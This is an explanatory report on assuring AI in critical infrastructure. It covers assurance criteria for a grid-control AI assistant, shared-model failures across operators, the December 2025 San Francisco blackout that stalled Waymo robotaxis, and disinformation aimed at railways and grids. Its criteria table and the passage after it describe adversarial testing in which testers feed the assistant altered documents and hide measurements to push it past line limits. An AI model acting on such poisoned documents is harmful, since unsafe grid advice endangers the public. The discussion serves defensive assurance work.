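Thapa and colleagues propose five assurance criteria based on a mismatch between research and practice. Researchers usually test AI security offline, with full access to the model and a clearly defined system. A control room runs day and night, offers few chances to test, and depends on old equipment, and its staff often cannot inspect the vendor's model. The criteria are meant to show whether a safeguard would still be useful under those conditions. They are general, so the claims, evidence and figures below are invented to show how the criteria could apply to the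 assistant.

| Criterion | Claim | Supporting evidence | A finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment time | Staff contain the effects of a bad switching action within 20 minutes | Timed, unannounced drills on every shift | A night shift takes 26 minutes |
| Explainability | Operators reject at least nine in ten unsafe recommendations | Simulator trials with planted errors, during floods of alarms | Operators accept as many errors with the sources on screen as without them |
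| Adversarial robustness | No single false document leads the assistant to recommend exceeding a line's limit | Hired testers who alter documents, hide measurements and combine the two | The assistant resists each trick alone but fails when the testers combine them |
| Supply-chain risk | Staff know the origin of every model, document and update, and can restore the previous version within ten minutes | An inventory; digital signatures; timed rollbacks | The assistant quotes a notice that is not in the inventory |
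| Incident response | Staff can reconstruct what the assistant read and recommended, and can run the grid without it | An investigation exercise; a week of work without the assistant | The vendor cannot say which version was running |

The second claim is about what people do with an explanation. Many researchers judge explanations as a property of the model, for example by measuring how strongly each input affected the output. Thapa and colleagues want explanations that help someone decide whether to trust, escalate or override a recommendation. For the overloaded lines, a useful explanation would be "This assumes a limit of 500 megawatts, from a notice received on Tuesday; the limit in the network model is 400." The operator would then know what to check and with whom.

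Attackers can combine methods, so testing the assistant's robustness to one method at a time is not enough. Five methods make ten pairs, so testing remains manageable if the team concentrates on pairs and does not try every longer combination.

A digital signature proves who sent a notice and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the notice is right. An intruder inside the vendor's network could sign a wrong limit, and so could an engineer who made a typing error. Thapa and colleagues therefore want operators to combine records of origin with tests of the assistant's behaviour, restrictions on what it can do, and a way to restore earlier versions.

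For the fifth claim, staff would need to preserve each question, the passages the assistant retrieved, its answer and the model version, in addition to the conventional records of logins and network traffic. They would also have to agree with the vendor in advance on who can switch the assistant off.

### Twenty minutes to undo a mistake

Thapa and colleagues prefer to measure the time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until staff have confirmed that it is contained. Other researchers often measure how accurately or quickly a detector notices an attack. Suppose the two overloaded lines can carry 450 megawatts for 20 minutes before protection disconnects them. The response might go like this, again with invented figures.

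| Step | Minutes | Minutes if the operator can undo a recent action alone |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm shows the overload | 4 | 4 |
| Staff check that the alarm is real | 4 | 4 |
| The operator connects it with the recent switching | 5 | 5 |
| The operator asks the vendor which limit is right | 5 | 0 |
| The shift manager approves the reversal | 4 | 0 |
| The operator reconnects the third line | 3 | 3 |
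| Staff confirm that all three lines are within limits | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 17 |

A better detector that raised the alarm after one minute would reduce the total from 26 to 23 minutes, which is still too long. Allowing the operator to undo a recent action before investigating it brings the total down to 17. But the breaker on the third line might really be faulty, and staff would then need another option, such as starting a power station near the city or asking large customers to use less electricity.

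The calculation also assumes that an alarm will go off. If the alarm system took its limits from the same false notice, it would treat 450 megawatts as normal, and the first sign of trouble might be a line disconnecting. The alarm limits should therefore come from a source that the assistant's documents cannot change.

Security teams are used to having much more time. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, against 42 days for the industry as a whole. The figures come from his own company, and well-monitored organisations probably also have more staff and money, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Even 5 days is 360 times as long as the lines in the example can stay overloaded. Control room staff would have to contain the overload long before the security team knew there had been an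 attack.

### One model in many control rooms

Suppose two neighbouring grid operators, North and South, have bought the same assistant. Each has a careful safety case. North's includes the boundary assumption that South can send it 200 megawatts in an emergency, and South's makes the same assumption about North. Records from the past ten years support both assumptions, because the two grids have rarely had emergencies at the same time.

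The vendor updates the model overnight, and the new version misreads a common type of notice about line limits. During a storm a week later, both control rooms that use the model accept its bad advice on the same afternoon. Both lose lines, and neither has power to spare for the other. The two failures are not independent, because the shared model is a common cause.

Neither company would have found this fault by checking its own case more carefully. North's test results cover only its own control room, and its ten years of records come from a time when the two companies used different tools. North may not know what South has bought. The vendor knows both customers, but doesn't know that they rely on each other in an emergency. Only someone who can see both the customer list and the emergency arrangements could find the fault.

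Thapa and colleagues describe several things operators can share, including a model, an online service, a software library, a collection of documents and a channel for updates. Buying from different vendors may not prevent this, since two products with different names can depend on the same model. An inventory of each product's AI components would reveal the shared model, but Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for making such inventories immature. They recommend that operators share information about incidents and identify which components or updates the affected companies have in common.

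An industry body could collect some of this information. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes a project by EPRI, a research organisation for the electricity industry, to produce a shared risk framework and templates for vendors and utilities to record an AI system's risks. The founding members include PJM, Microsoft and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. If the templates had fields for the underlying model a product uses and when each customer installs updates, NERC could compare the answers from neighbouring grids.

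North could then add a claim to its own case, such as "No neighbour that we rely on installs the same update within 30 days of us." A shared calendar would support the claim, and an unannounced update by the vendor would defeat it. The delay gives the first company time to discover a fault before the second is exposed. But thirty days of calm weather provide little evidence about a fault that matters only in a storm, and a delay is dangerous when the update repairs a serious security weakness. The delay also doesn't protect against a false notice that an equipment maker sends to all its customers on the same morning.

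Withdrawing a faulty model also takes the assistant away from every company that uses it at once. Lee raises a similar case, asking operators to consider whether they could still run their systems manually if an AI supplier failed and its product disappeared overnight. If North and South have both let their manual skills fade, they will be short of experienced staff on the same day, and neither can lend people to the other.

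## The San Francisco power failure that stalled driverless taxis

Many machines can depend on one team of people, just as neighbouring control rooms can depend on one model. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, sometimes send remote staff requests for advice. On Saturday 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off electricity to almost a third of San Francisco. That evening Waymo's cars sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly. Some cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes, and three of them got in the way of firefighters or an ambulance.

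### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Sources differ on how many customers of the utility PG&E lost power. Fortune (2025) reports 130,000 at one point, and 24.hu's *Az út közepén robbantak le a Waymo önvezető taxijai egy áramszünet miatt* (2025) reports about 120,000 people. Fast Company's later investigation put the number at more than 137,000 customers, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. Part of the difference may come from the word "customer", which usually means an account and can cover a single flat or a whole office. The total also changes as crews restore power.

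Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then go in turn. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote assistance that it may go, and it stays where it is until advice arrives. The remote worker advises on the safest action but does not drive the car, which typically then proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

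Three sources together give a fairly full timeline. Waymo (2026) filed a response with the state's Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. Two weeks later, the city's transport agency filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

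| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | City |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled car stops it, and it arrives 40 minutes late | City |
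| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew in Grant Avenue | City |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire truck there | Text messages |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold | City |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of blocked streets reach their peak | City |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana tells the mayor that all cars have pulled over or are heading to base | Text messages |

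### Waymo's account and the city's

Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It said a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion. According to the January filing, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, though in over 96 per cent of cases the car later drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

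San Francisco officials report that emergency dispatchers took 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and that most had nothing to do with robotaxis. But dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Officials believe these figures are too low because staff were busy with the emergency and recorded only some of what they saw.

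The two accounts are mostly consistent, since thousands of successful crossings and hundreds of long waits can happen on the same evening. They conflict about the early afternoon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during the first hours, but a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* also describes a complaint about a robotaxi stopped at a dark signal, made 15 minutes after the fire department was called to the substation. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city documented at least four.

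### Where the reported figures come from

About a year later, Fast Company published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of documents from public bodies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to GSMinfo, the investigation's main figures for the outage were nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, about 60 cars moved by hand, and 31 calls from dispatchers. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, had already heard all three figures at a public hearing on 2 March 2026.

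The number of stops comes from Waymo's filing and the number of calls from the city's, so the many news reports that repeat these figures do not independently confirm them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a conference on 9 January at which Waymo did not disclose its total. The company released the figure three weeks later, after being pressed for it.

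The figure of about 60 cars is less certain. Waymo wrote only that staff had retrieved the cars in the remaining stoppages, which means fewer than 4 per cent of 1,593, or 63 at most. The city rounded this to "as many as 64". SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote "at least 63", which treats the maximum as a minimum unless Waymo gave the hearing an exact number. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports more than 60. The count includes cars that had already parked out of the way of traffic.

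SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it confuses stops with cars. The 1,593 stops involved 829 cars, which stopped an average of 1.9 times each.

### Forty answers a minute

A remote team that copes well on most days can fall far behind within half an hour. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 requests arrive each minute and staff clear 40. After 30 minutes, 600 requests would be waiting.

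requests waiting = (arrivals per minute − clearances per minute) × minutes

wait for a new request = requests waiting ÷ clearances per minute

The backlog grows by 20 requests a minute, so after 30 minutes 600 are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes. If 20 requests a minute is normal, the same staff are idle half the time, and no test on a normal day would reveal the problem.

Recovery is also slow. If arrivals then fall to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes an hour to clear. A similar backlog may explain why reports of blocked streets peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. A simpler reason is that Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and the cars still had to drive through dark junctions to park or return to their depots.

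| Change | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many staff (80 cleared a minute) | 0 | Very short |
| Cars settle half the cases themselves (30 arrive a minute) | 0 | Very short |
| After 10 minutes, an alarm prompts managers to halve the arrivals | 0, after a peak of 200 | 5 minutes at the peak |
| Twice as many cars and twice as many staff | 1,200 | 15 minutes |

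In the last row, a growing company doubles both its fleet and its staff. The wait stays the same, but twice as many cars stand in the same streets.

Waymo has not published its real rates. It has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 worked at once and each request took 1 minute and 45 seconds, they would clear 40 requests a minute. A real backlog would level off sooner than the invented one because a waiting car has no reason to send a second request, and a backlog of 600 would include nearly three-quarters of the cars in the area. However, Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate problem.

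The order in which staff answer cars also affects emergency vehicles. Suppose that 10 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking fire engines or ambulances. If staff answer in order of arrival, some of those 10 wait 15 minutes. If staff take them first, all 10 get an answer within 15 seconds. But staff need to know which cars they are, and on 20 December the people who could have told them were on hold. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the hotline, which was supposed to help when a car could not move.

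### Why a safe stop can become dangerous

If a single driverless car can't determine whether to cross a dark junction, stopping is usually the right choice. Other drivers can go round it, and it is less likely to hurt anyone than if it crossed by mistake. This assumes that few other cars are stopping nearby.

Suppose that an ambulance can take any of three routes, and that on a normal day a stopped car blocks each route 2 per cent of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three are blocked with a probability of

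0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or 8 times in a million. During a blackout, suppose each route is blocked 30 per cent of the time. The probability rises to 0.027, or about once in 37 journeys. Each route is 15 times as likely to be blocked, but the ambulance is more than 3,000 times as likely to have no way through. The true figure could be worse, because a blackout affects neighbouring streets together.

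Engineers who assess one car at a time will not find this hazard, since every car in the example does what they intended.

### Which claims in Waymo's safety case covered the outage?

Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* describes the company's approach to safety cases. The top claim is that there is no unreasonable risk. Under that claim, the company sorts hazards into three layers: architectural hazards in the design of the vehicle and its systems, behavioural hazards in how the car drives, and operational hazards while the service is running. Engineers predict how safe a new version will be, compare the prediction with what happens on the road, and revise the case. Reviewers check whether the argument and the evidence are credible.

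The paper describes a method, and Waymo does not seem to have published the complete safety case, so outsiders can see the layers but cannot check the claims in them. The claims below are hypothetical and show what a safety case would have needed for the evening of 20 December.

| Claim | Likely layer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop | Behavioural | Largely held, with over 7,000 signals crossed |
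| A car that is unsure waits for advice | Behavioural | Held, and added to the congestion |
| Remote staff answer promptly even when a whole district asks at once | Operational | Failed from about 5 pm |
| The hotline answers first responders promptly | Operational | Failed; one call lasted 53 minutes |
| Waymo can clear its cars from the streets when its own facilities lose power | Operational | Unclear; the recall began at 3 pm, but cars were still returning after 8 pm |
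| However many cars stop, emergency vehicles can get through | None of the three, clearly | Failed at least three times |

The operational layer can include claims about remote staff, and Waymo's explanation suggests how such a claim could become outdated. The company introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, out of caution, and they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it said it was refining them to match its current scale. A claim that remote staff answer promptly was therefore true only up to a certain number of cars and dark signals. If the safety case included working signals as a boundary assumption, a fire in one substation made that assumption false.

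On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency in San Francisco and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. In an assurance case, this incident would already have been a defeater for the claim about the hotline.

It isn't obvious who should be responsible for the last claim in the table, because it concerns all the company's cars together and the streets around them. The claim would also be harder to support if a competitor's cars stopped at the same junctions.

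### What the crash record can settle

At the hearing, Waymo's government relations director for California, Michael Magee, said that the company's cars in San Francisco have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. The figures are Waymo's own, and the company compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). In an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo's vehicles caused no injuries. This is consistent with a good record, but the analysis does not compare the vehicles with human drivers.

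Even if the 88 per cent figure is exactly right, it measures only crashes. A car that stands in a junction for 40 minutes covers no distance and probably hits nobody, so it leaves the crash rate unchanged. Crash statistics also leave out the patient waiting for the ambulance. And because the figure is an average over many millions of miles, driven almost entirely on ordinary days, one bad evening barely changes it.

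Human drivers also make mistakes at traffic lights that have lost power, but they do not all wait for guidance from the same 70 advisers, so their mistakes are less likely to close a whole district at once.

Robotaxis could still be the better choice overall if they prevent enough serious crashes. To work that out, San Francisco would have to compare the injuries avoided with the harm from delayed ambulances and fire engines. The city did not keep its records for that purpose, and Waymo treats where each stop happened and how long it lasted as confidential.

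### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark. At the hearing, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance. The company also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

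William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued after the outage that the jams could have been avoided if the cars had not needed the human check. Removing the check would remove the queue, at least for dark signals, but the check was there to prevent crashes, so removing it requires evidence that the cars are safe without it. If all 7,000 crossings were free of collisions, the rule of thumb for failure-free trials would support a claim of at most one collision in about 2,300 crossings. That is not very reassuring for a fleet that can cross thousands of dark signals in a day, and remote staff had approved some of the 7,000 crossings.

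Waymo declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without the ratio, nobody outside the company can repeat the queue calculation with real figures.

### What the state and the city did

San Francisco could not simply order changes, because the state regulates driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses them to carry passengers.

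Six days after the outage, the DMV said it was writing rules that would hold remote drivers and assistants to high standards of "safety, accountability, and responsiveness", according to Awesome Capital's *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). State law also lets emergency services order driverless cars out of an area. At the hearing, supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the law's 30-second limit with the wait of about 50 minutes on the hotline. California will introduce fines in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026).

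The city asked the Public Utilities Commission to go further and require every company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, test it with them in exercises, and revise it as the fleet grows. The city also wanted data on the number, length and location of stops. Waymo told the commission, in answer to its questions, that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue that belonged in the rulemaking.

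The first results of the proceeding do little to address the city's concerns. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, suspended permits, changes to operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on stoppages or emergency plans. The proposal had no legal effect until the commissioners voted for it, which they could do on 8 October at the earliest. The proceeding stays open for later decisions.

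San Francisco has meanwhile done what it can under its existing powers. It uses geofences, boundaries on the cars' digital maps, to keep robotaxis away from large events. The transportation authorities of San Francisco and a neighbouring county are also using a federal grant to develop emergency protocols.

### The strandings of July and November 2026

On 4 July, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped around a dozen Waymo cars after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran flat, and tow trucks had to remove several. Later that month the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California's transportation secretary for stricter rules for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

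This looks only partly like the blackout. On both evenings, many cars got into trouble in the same place at once, and the company had to send people to fetch some of them. But published reports of this incident do not mention a backlog of requests, and faster advice would not have helped cars that had nowhere to go.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the water and blocked junctions. The company paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). In May it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and it had then tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. TuttoTech suggests that Waymo's cars now stop when in doubt, which protects the passengers but obstructs the street. If so, the cars failed much as they did in the December blackout, when one condition also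 made many of them uncertain at the same time and each of them stopped. Nobody has reported whether remote staff were overloaded, so the evidence does not show that a backlog of requests to them was to blame again. Waymo's fix after the blackout would not have helped in any case, because it concerns traffic lights that have lost power.

The DMV's strictest action that month concerned a different fault. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone on 5 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The DMV could likewise make permission to operate conditional on performance in emergencies.

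Waymo acted earlier the next time. After several days of talks with the city, it stopped its service at 4 am on 23 November, before the next storms arrived. Taking the cars off the road protects the whole city without requiring any car to judge how deep the water is. But it depends on a forecast, and an earthquake could put out the signals, damage the roads and start fires without warning. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. A drill could provide some of that proof. The company could simulate requests from every car in the city at once, cut the power to one of its depots, and have dispatchers time how long they wait for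 an answer on the hotline.

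## False information that stops trains or overloads a grid

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England without damaging the railway. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped the trains and sent staff to the bridge, which was intact.

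In Lancaster, a false belief stopped trains the same night it arose, without anyone having to break into the railway's systems. People tend, however, to think of disinformation as long political campaigns, as Oxley observes in *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, and the British annex of 2023 likewise treats mass deception as a political risk.

### Ninety minutes at Carlisle Bridge

Network Rail learned of the picture of the damaged bridge in the early hours of Thursday, and the line reopened by 2 am, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025). 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the stoppage lasted about an hour and a half, so it probably began around 12:30 am, and that 32 passenger and freight services were delayed. Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated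 Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, also gives the number as 32 but writes that operators halted the trains.

The evidence that AI made the picture is thin. GDN Online reports that a BBC journalist used an AI chatbot to identify places in the picture that somebody may have altered. A chatbot can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so this supports only a suspicion. Two weeks after the stoppage, CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm note, still described the picture's precise origin as unverified and said that nobody had opened a formal investigation. Yet OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, classes the event as an AI incident. The intact bridge proves that the picture was false. Whether the forger used AI or ordinary editing software made no difference to the passengers,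 but it determines whether the event belongs in a count of AI incidents.

Rail officials took the picture "at face value", according to Futurism's *Train Stopping*. *Railways*, the rail minister's written answer to parliament (Hendy, 2025), says instead that Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. Under Network Rail's protocols, staff warn drivers, stop trains and inspect the site while checking the report against cameras, drivers' accounts and structural monitoring. Hendy does not specify which of these sources helped in Lancaster, or whether any could have cleared the bridge before the inspectors did.

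### Exposing a fake and checking a bridge

Journalists also struggle to recognise such pictures in a hurry. After two trains collided near Adamuz in southern Spain in January 2026, the radio network Cadena SER published an AI-generated picture of the wreck on its website. The picture carried the watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model, and showed misshapen fire engines. Cadena SER removed it within minutes and apologised, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Las redes se llenan de falsas imágenes creadas con inteligencia artificial* (2026). Newsrooms with trained photojournalists quickly recognised another picture of the crash as a fake, because the scenery did not match the area and both trains belonged to the operator Iryo, when only one of the real trains did. Checking for such errors would not have helped in Lancaster, because the forged picture showed the right bridge from a real viewpoint.

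Even a perfect detector of fake images would not have shown Network Rail whether the bridge was safe. An earthquake had just shaken the area, so the bridge could have been damaged even though the picture was forged. An authentic photograph could also mislead if it was years old or showed another bridge.

Fake pictures showed three stations near Bhagalpur, India, under water, but railway staff had better evidence and trains kept running. Eastern Railway was already patrolling the tracks day and night for the monsoon and receiving live data from the water and weather authorities, according to the newspaper Dainik Jagran, whose report relies on the railway's own statements. Staff could not simply dismiss alarming reports, because track near New Farakka had subsided the week before and the railway had diverted trains.

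### Half-price electricity at the worst time

A false message could also lead people to overload a grid. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2020) considers a fake text message that offers a 50 per cent discount on electricity from 8 pm to 10 pm. People who believe it charge their cars or run appliances during the evening peak, and the extra load disconnects power lines.

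The survey was the only part of this study that collected data on people. Its 5,124 participants lived in five American cities, including New York and Los Angeles. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and received 50 cents each. Each participant saw one of four versions of the message, sent by either a stranger or a friend, with or without a link. Most then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to shift their electricity use and to forward the message, while others said how many friends would have to send it first. Raman and colleagues present the answers in charts but don't report the overall share of participants who would act.

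The same research group does report such shares for a fake text about a road accident. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2020), 89 per cent of 3,301 participants rated their likelihood of taking another route at 6 or more out of 10, and 55 per cent rated their likelihood of forwarding the message that high. We can probably infer little about electricity from these figures, since avoiding a reported accident is easy and prudent.

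To simulate behaviour, Raman and colleagues had to turn ratings into probabilities:

probability of acting = (rating ÷ 10)ⁿ, with n = 1, 2 or 3

A rating of 5 becomes 50, 25 or 12.5 per cent, depending on n. Larger values of n give lower percentages, to allow for people who exaggerate what they would do. The simulated attacker sends the message to between 10 and 30 per cent of a million people, and each recipient may forward it to up to three friends. Between 3.2 and 26.8 per cent of the population then act on it. ScienceAlert's *Weaponised disinformation could unleash city wide blackouts scientists warn* reports this range as a share of the people who receive the message, but it is a share of the whole population, including people the message never reaches.

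The range depends heavily on how far people forward the message. In a 2019 draft of the paper by Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, the message keeps spreading for hours, and 11 to 30 per cent of people act on it after the attacker contacts 20 per cent. The published version assumes that forwarding stops after one round, because other researchers had found that most online sharing ends by then.

### When the lines disconnect

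The real plan of London's distribution network is not public, so Raman and colleagues built their own on the assumption that power lines follow roads. Each building counts as one household, and each street has a single route back to one of nine substations. A line disconnects if

(peak load during the attack − normal peak load) ÷ normal peak load > 10 per cent

and everything beyond it loses power too.

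Electric cars matter so much here because a few of them can overload a street's supply. Suppose 100 homes have a normal combined peak of 150 kilowatts, and the supply can carry 15 kilowatts more. A car charger draws 7 kilowatts. If three owners who usually charge after midnight plug in at eight, during the peak, they add 21 kilowatts and the street loses power. With a margin of 20 per cent, or 30 kilowatts, it would take five owners to cause the outage.

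The simulations show the same sensitivity. When 20 per cent of households have electric cars, 17 per cent of people follow the message, and the lines can take an extra 10 per cent, 35.4 per cent of consumers lose power. The share falls to 5.9 per cent if the lines can take an extra 15 per cent, and to 1.4 per cent if they can take an extra 20. The whole city loses power when the grid is heavily loaded, electric car ownership is 15 per cent, and the message goes to 30 per cent of the population and persuades people at the highest rate simulated. At the lowest rate, 5.6 per cent of residents lose power.

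Raman and colleagues leave offices, factories and any response by the utility out of their model. They argue that extra generation would not help because the lines are the bottleneck, and that a utility cutting demand would protect businesses before homes. These are fair points about the model, but an engineer might be able to supply a street by another route, which the model does not include.

### Do people respond to discounts?

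In *Using Disinformation to Cause a Blackout* (2020), the security expert Schneier called the idea interesting but was not sure the attack was practical. Response rates to genuine offers support his doubt. Users TCP's *Improving uptake of time-of-use tariffs* (2026) reports a field trial with British Gas in which the most effective type of email about a time-of-use tariff led 8.6 per cent of customers to click and 2.4 per cent to sign up. If 30 per cent of a city received a false offer and 2.4 per cent of them acted on it, only 0.7 per cent of the population would act, compared with at least 9.4 per cent in the simulations. The comparison is loose, because changing tariff is a bigger step than plugging in a car early, and a forger can promise a larger discount than any real company would.

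American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Threat from being Social* (2020) reports that electricity pricing programmes did well in small trials with volunteers but consistently failed to scale up. Two utilities that offered rebates to all their customers concluded that price alone was not enough.

Later work, such as *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks*, adds more models. Nobody seems to have tested a false discount on real households, and an ethical test would be hard to design. The study therefore shows that a heavily loaded network could fail if enough people acted together, but not that a text message would make them do so.

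### What an operator can claim

No operator can credibly claim that nobody will forge a picture or a discount, but the hazard such a forgery creates is inside the operator's own system. In a security-informed Hazop, a team could apply the word "more" to evening demand and list cold weather, a televised football final and a false discount among the causes, all of which overload the same line. The company could then claim that no street loses power if 5 per cent of its homes switch on a car charger together at the peak. Meter readings and load calculations could show that this claim is false, without anyone having to predict which rumour people will believe.

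A railway's claim would concern its response, for example that staff can establish the state of any bridge within 30 minutes of a report, at night, with two other reports open. The last condition matters because an attacker can choose when forged pictures appear and how many there are. If ten appeared at once, each showing a different bridge, a single team that needed 90 minutes per bridge would take 15 hours to check them all.

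### Stop first or verify first?

Network Rail does not seem to have published the cost of stopping trains at Lancaster. As a rough comparison, the government's reply in Moylan's *Written Question* estimates that the 13,921 trespass incidents on the railway in 2025/26 caused delays costing £85.5 million, or about £6,100 per incident.

If only cost matters, an operator should stop the trains when

probability that the report is true × loss from a missed warning > cost of stopping

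A sensible controller may stop trains because of a picture of a collapsed bridge that is probably fake, since missing a real collapse would cost far more than stopping. If a stop with an inspection costs £50,000 and missing a collapsed bridge costs £200 million, stopping is worthwhile when the report has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of being true.

Holding trains briefly while staff check cameras may cost even less. Suppose that only 2 of 1,000 reports are genuine, that each hold costs £5,000, and that the check dismisses 90 per cent of false reports but also 1 per cent of genuine ones. Suppose also that if trains keep running during the check, one reaches the damaged bridge before the check ends in a quarter of genuine cases.

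| Policy | Delays and inspections | Expected loss from missed warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all reports | £0 | £400 million | £400 million |
| Keep trains running during the check, then inspect doubtful cases | £5 million | £103 million | £108 million |
| Stop and inspect every time | £50 million | £0 | £50 million |
| Hold trains during the check, then inspect doubtful cases | £10 million | £4 million | £14 million |

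The last policy is close to the one Hendy describes. Its advantage depends on how reliably the check detects genuine cases. If cameras missed 1 genuine case in 10, as they might on an unlit bridge after midnight, the total would rise to about £50 million and the policy would have little or no advantage over inspecting every time.

Cheap forgery can also increase the number of false reports. With ten times as many false reports and still only 2 genuine ones, stopping every time would cost £499 million, more than ignoring all the reports. Holding and checking would cost about £104 million. A safety case that assumes a certain share of reports are genuine therefore needs to state that share, and the share needs to be measured continually.

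### Public reports and habits as inputs to AI

An operator with thousands of reports might want AI to sort them. A model trained on honest reports could learn that a clear photograph, an exact location and a recent earthquake all make damage more likely, and all three applied to the fake Lancaster picture. If 500 people forwarded the picture, the model might count them as 500 witnesses, although none had seen the bridge. Retraining after a year of hoaxes could cause the opposite error, because the model might learn to rank every picture of a collapsed bridge low, including real ones.

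A safer rule would let the model raise a report's priority but never close a report of structural damage. Closing one would require evidence from the railway's own cameras, sensors, drivers or inspectors. Hendy similarly writes that AI and public reports can be useful but "do not replace evidence".

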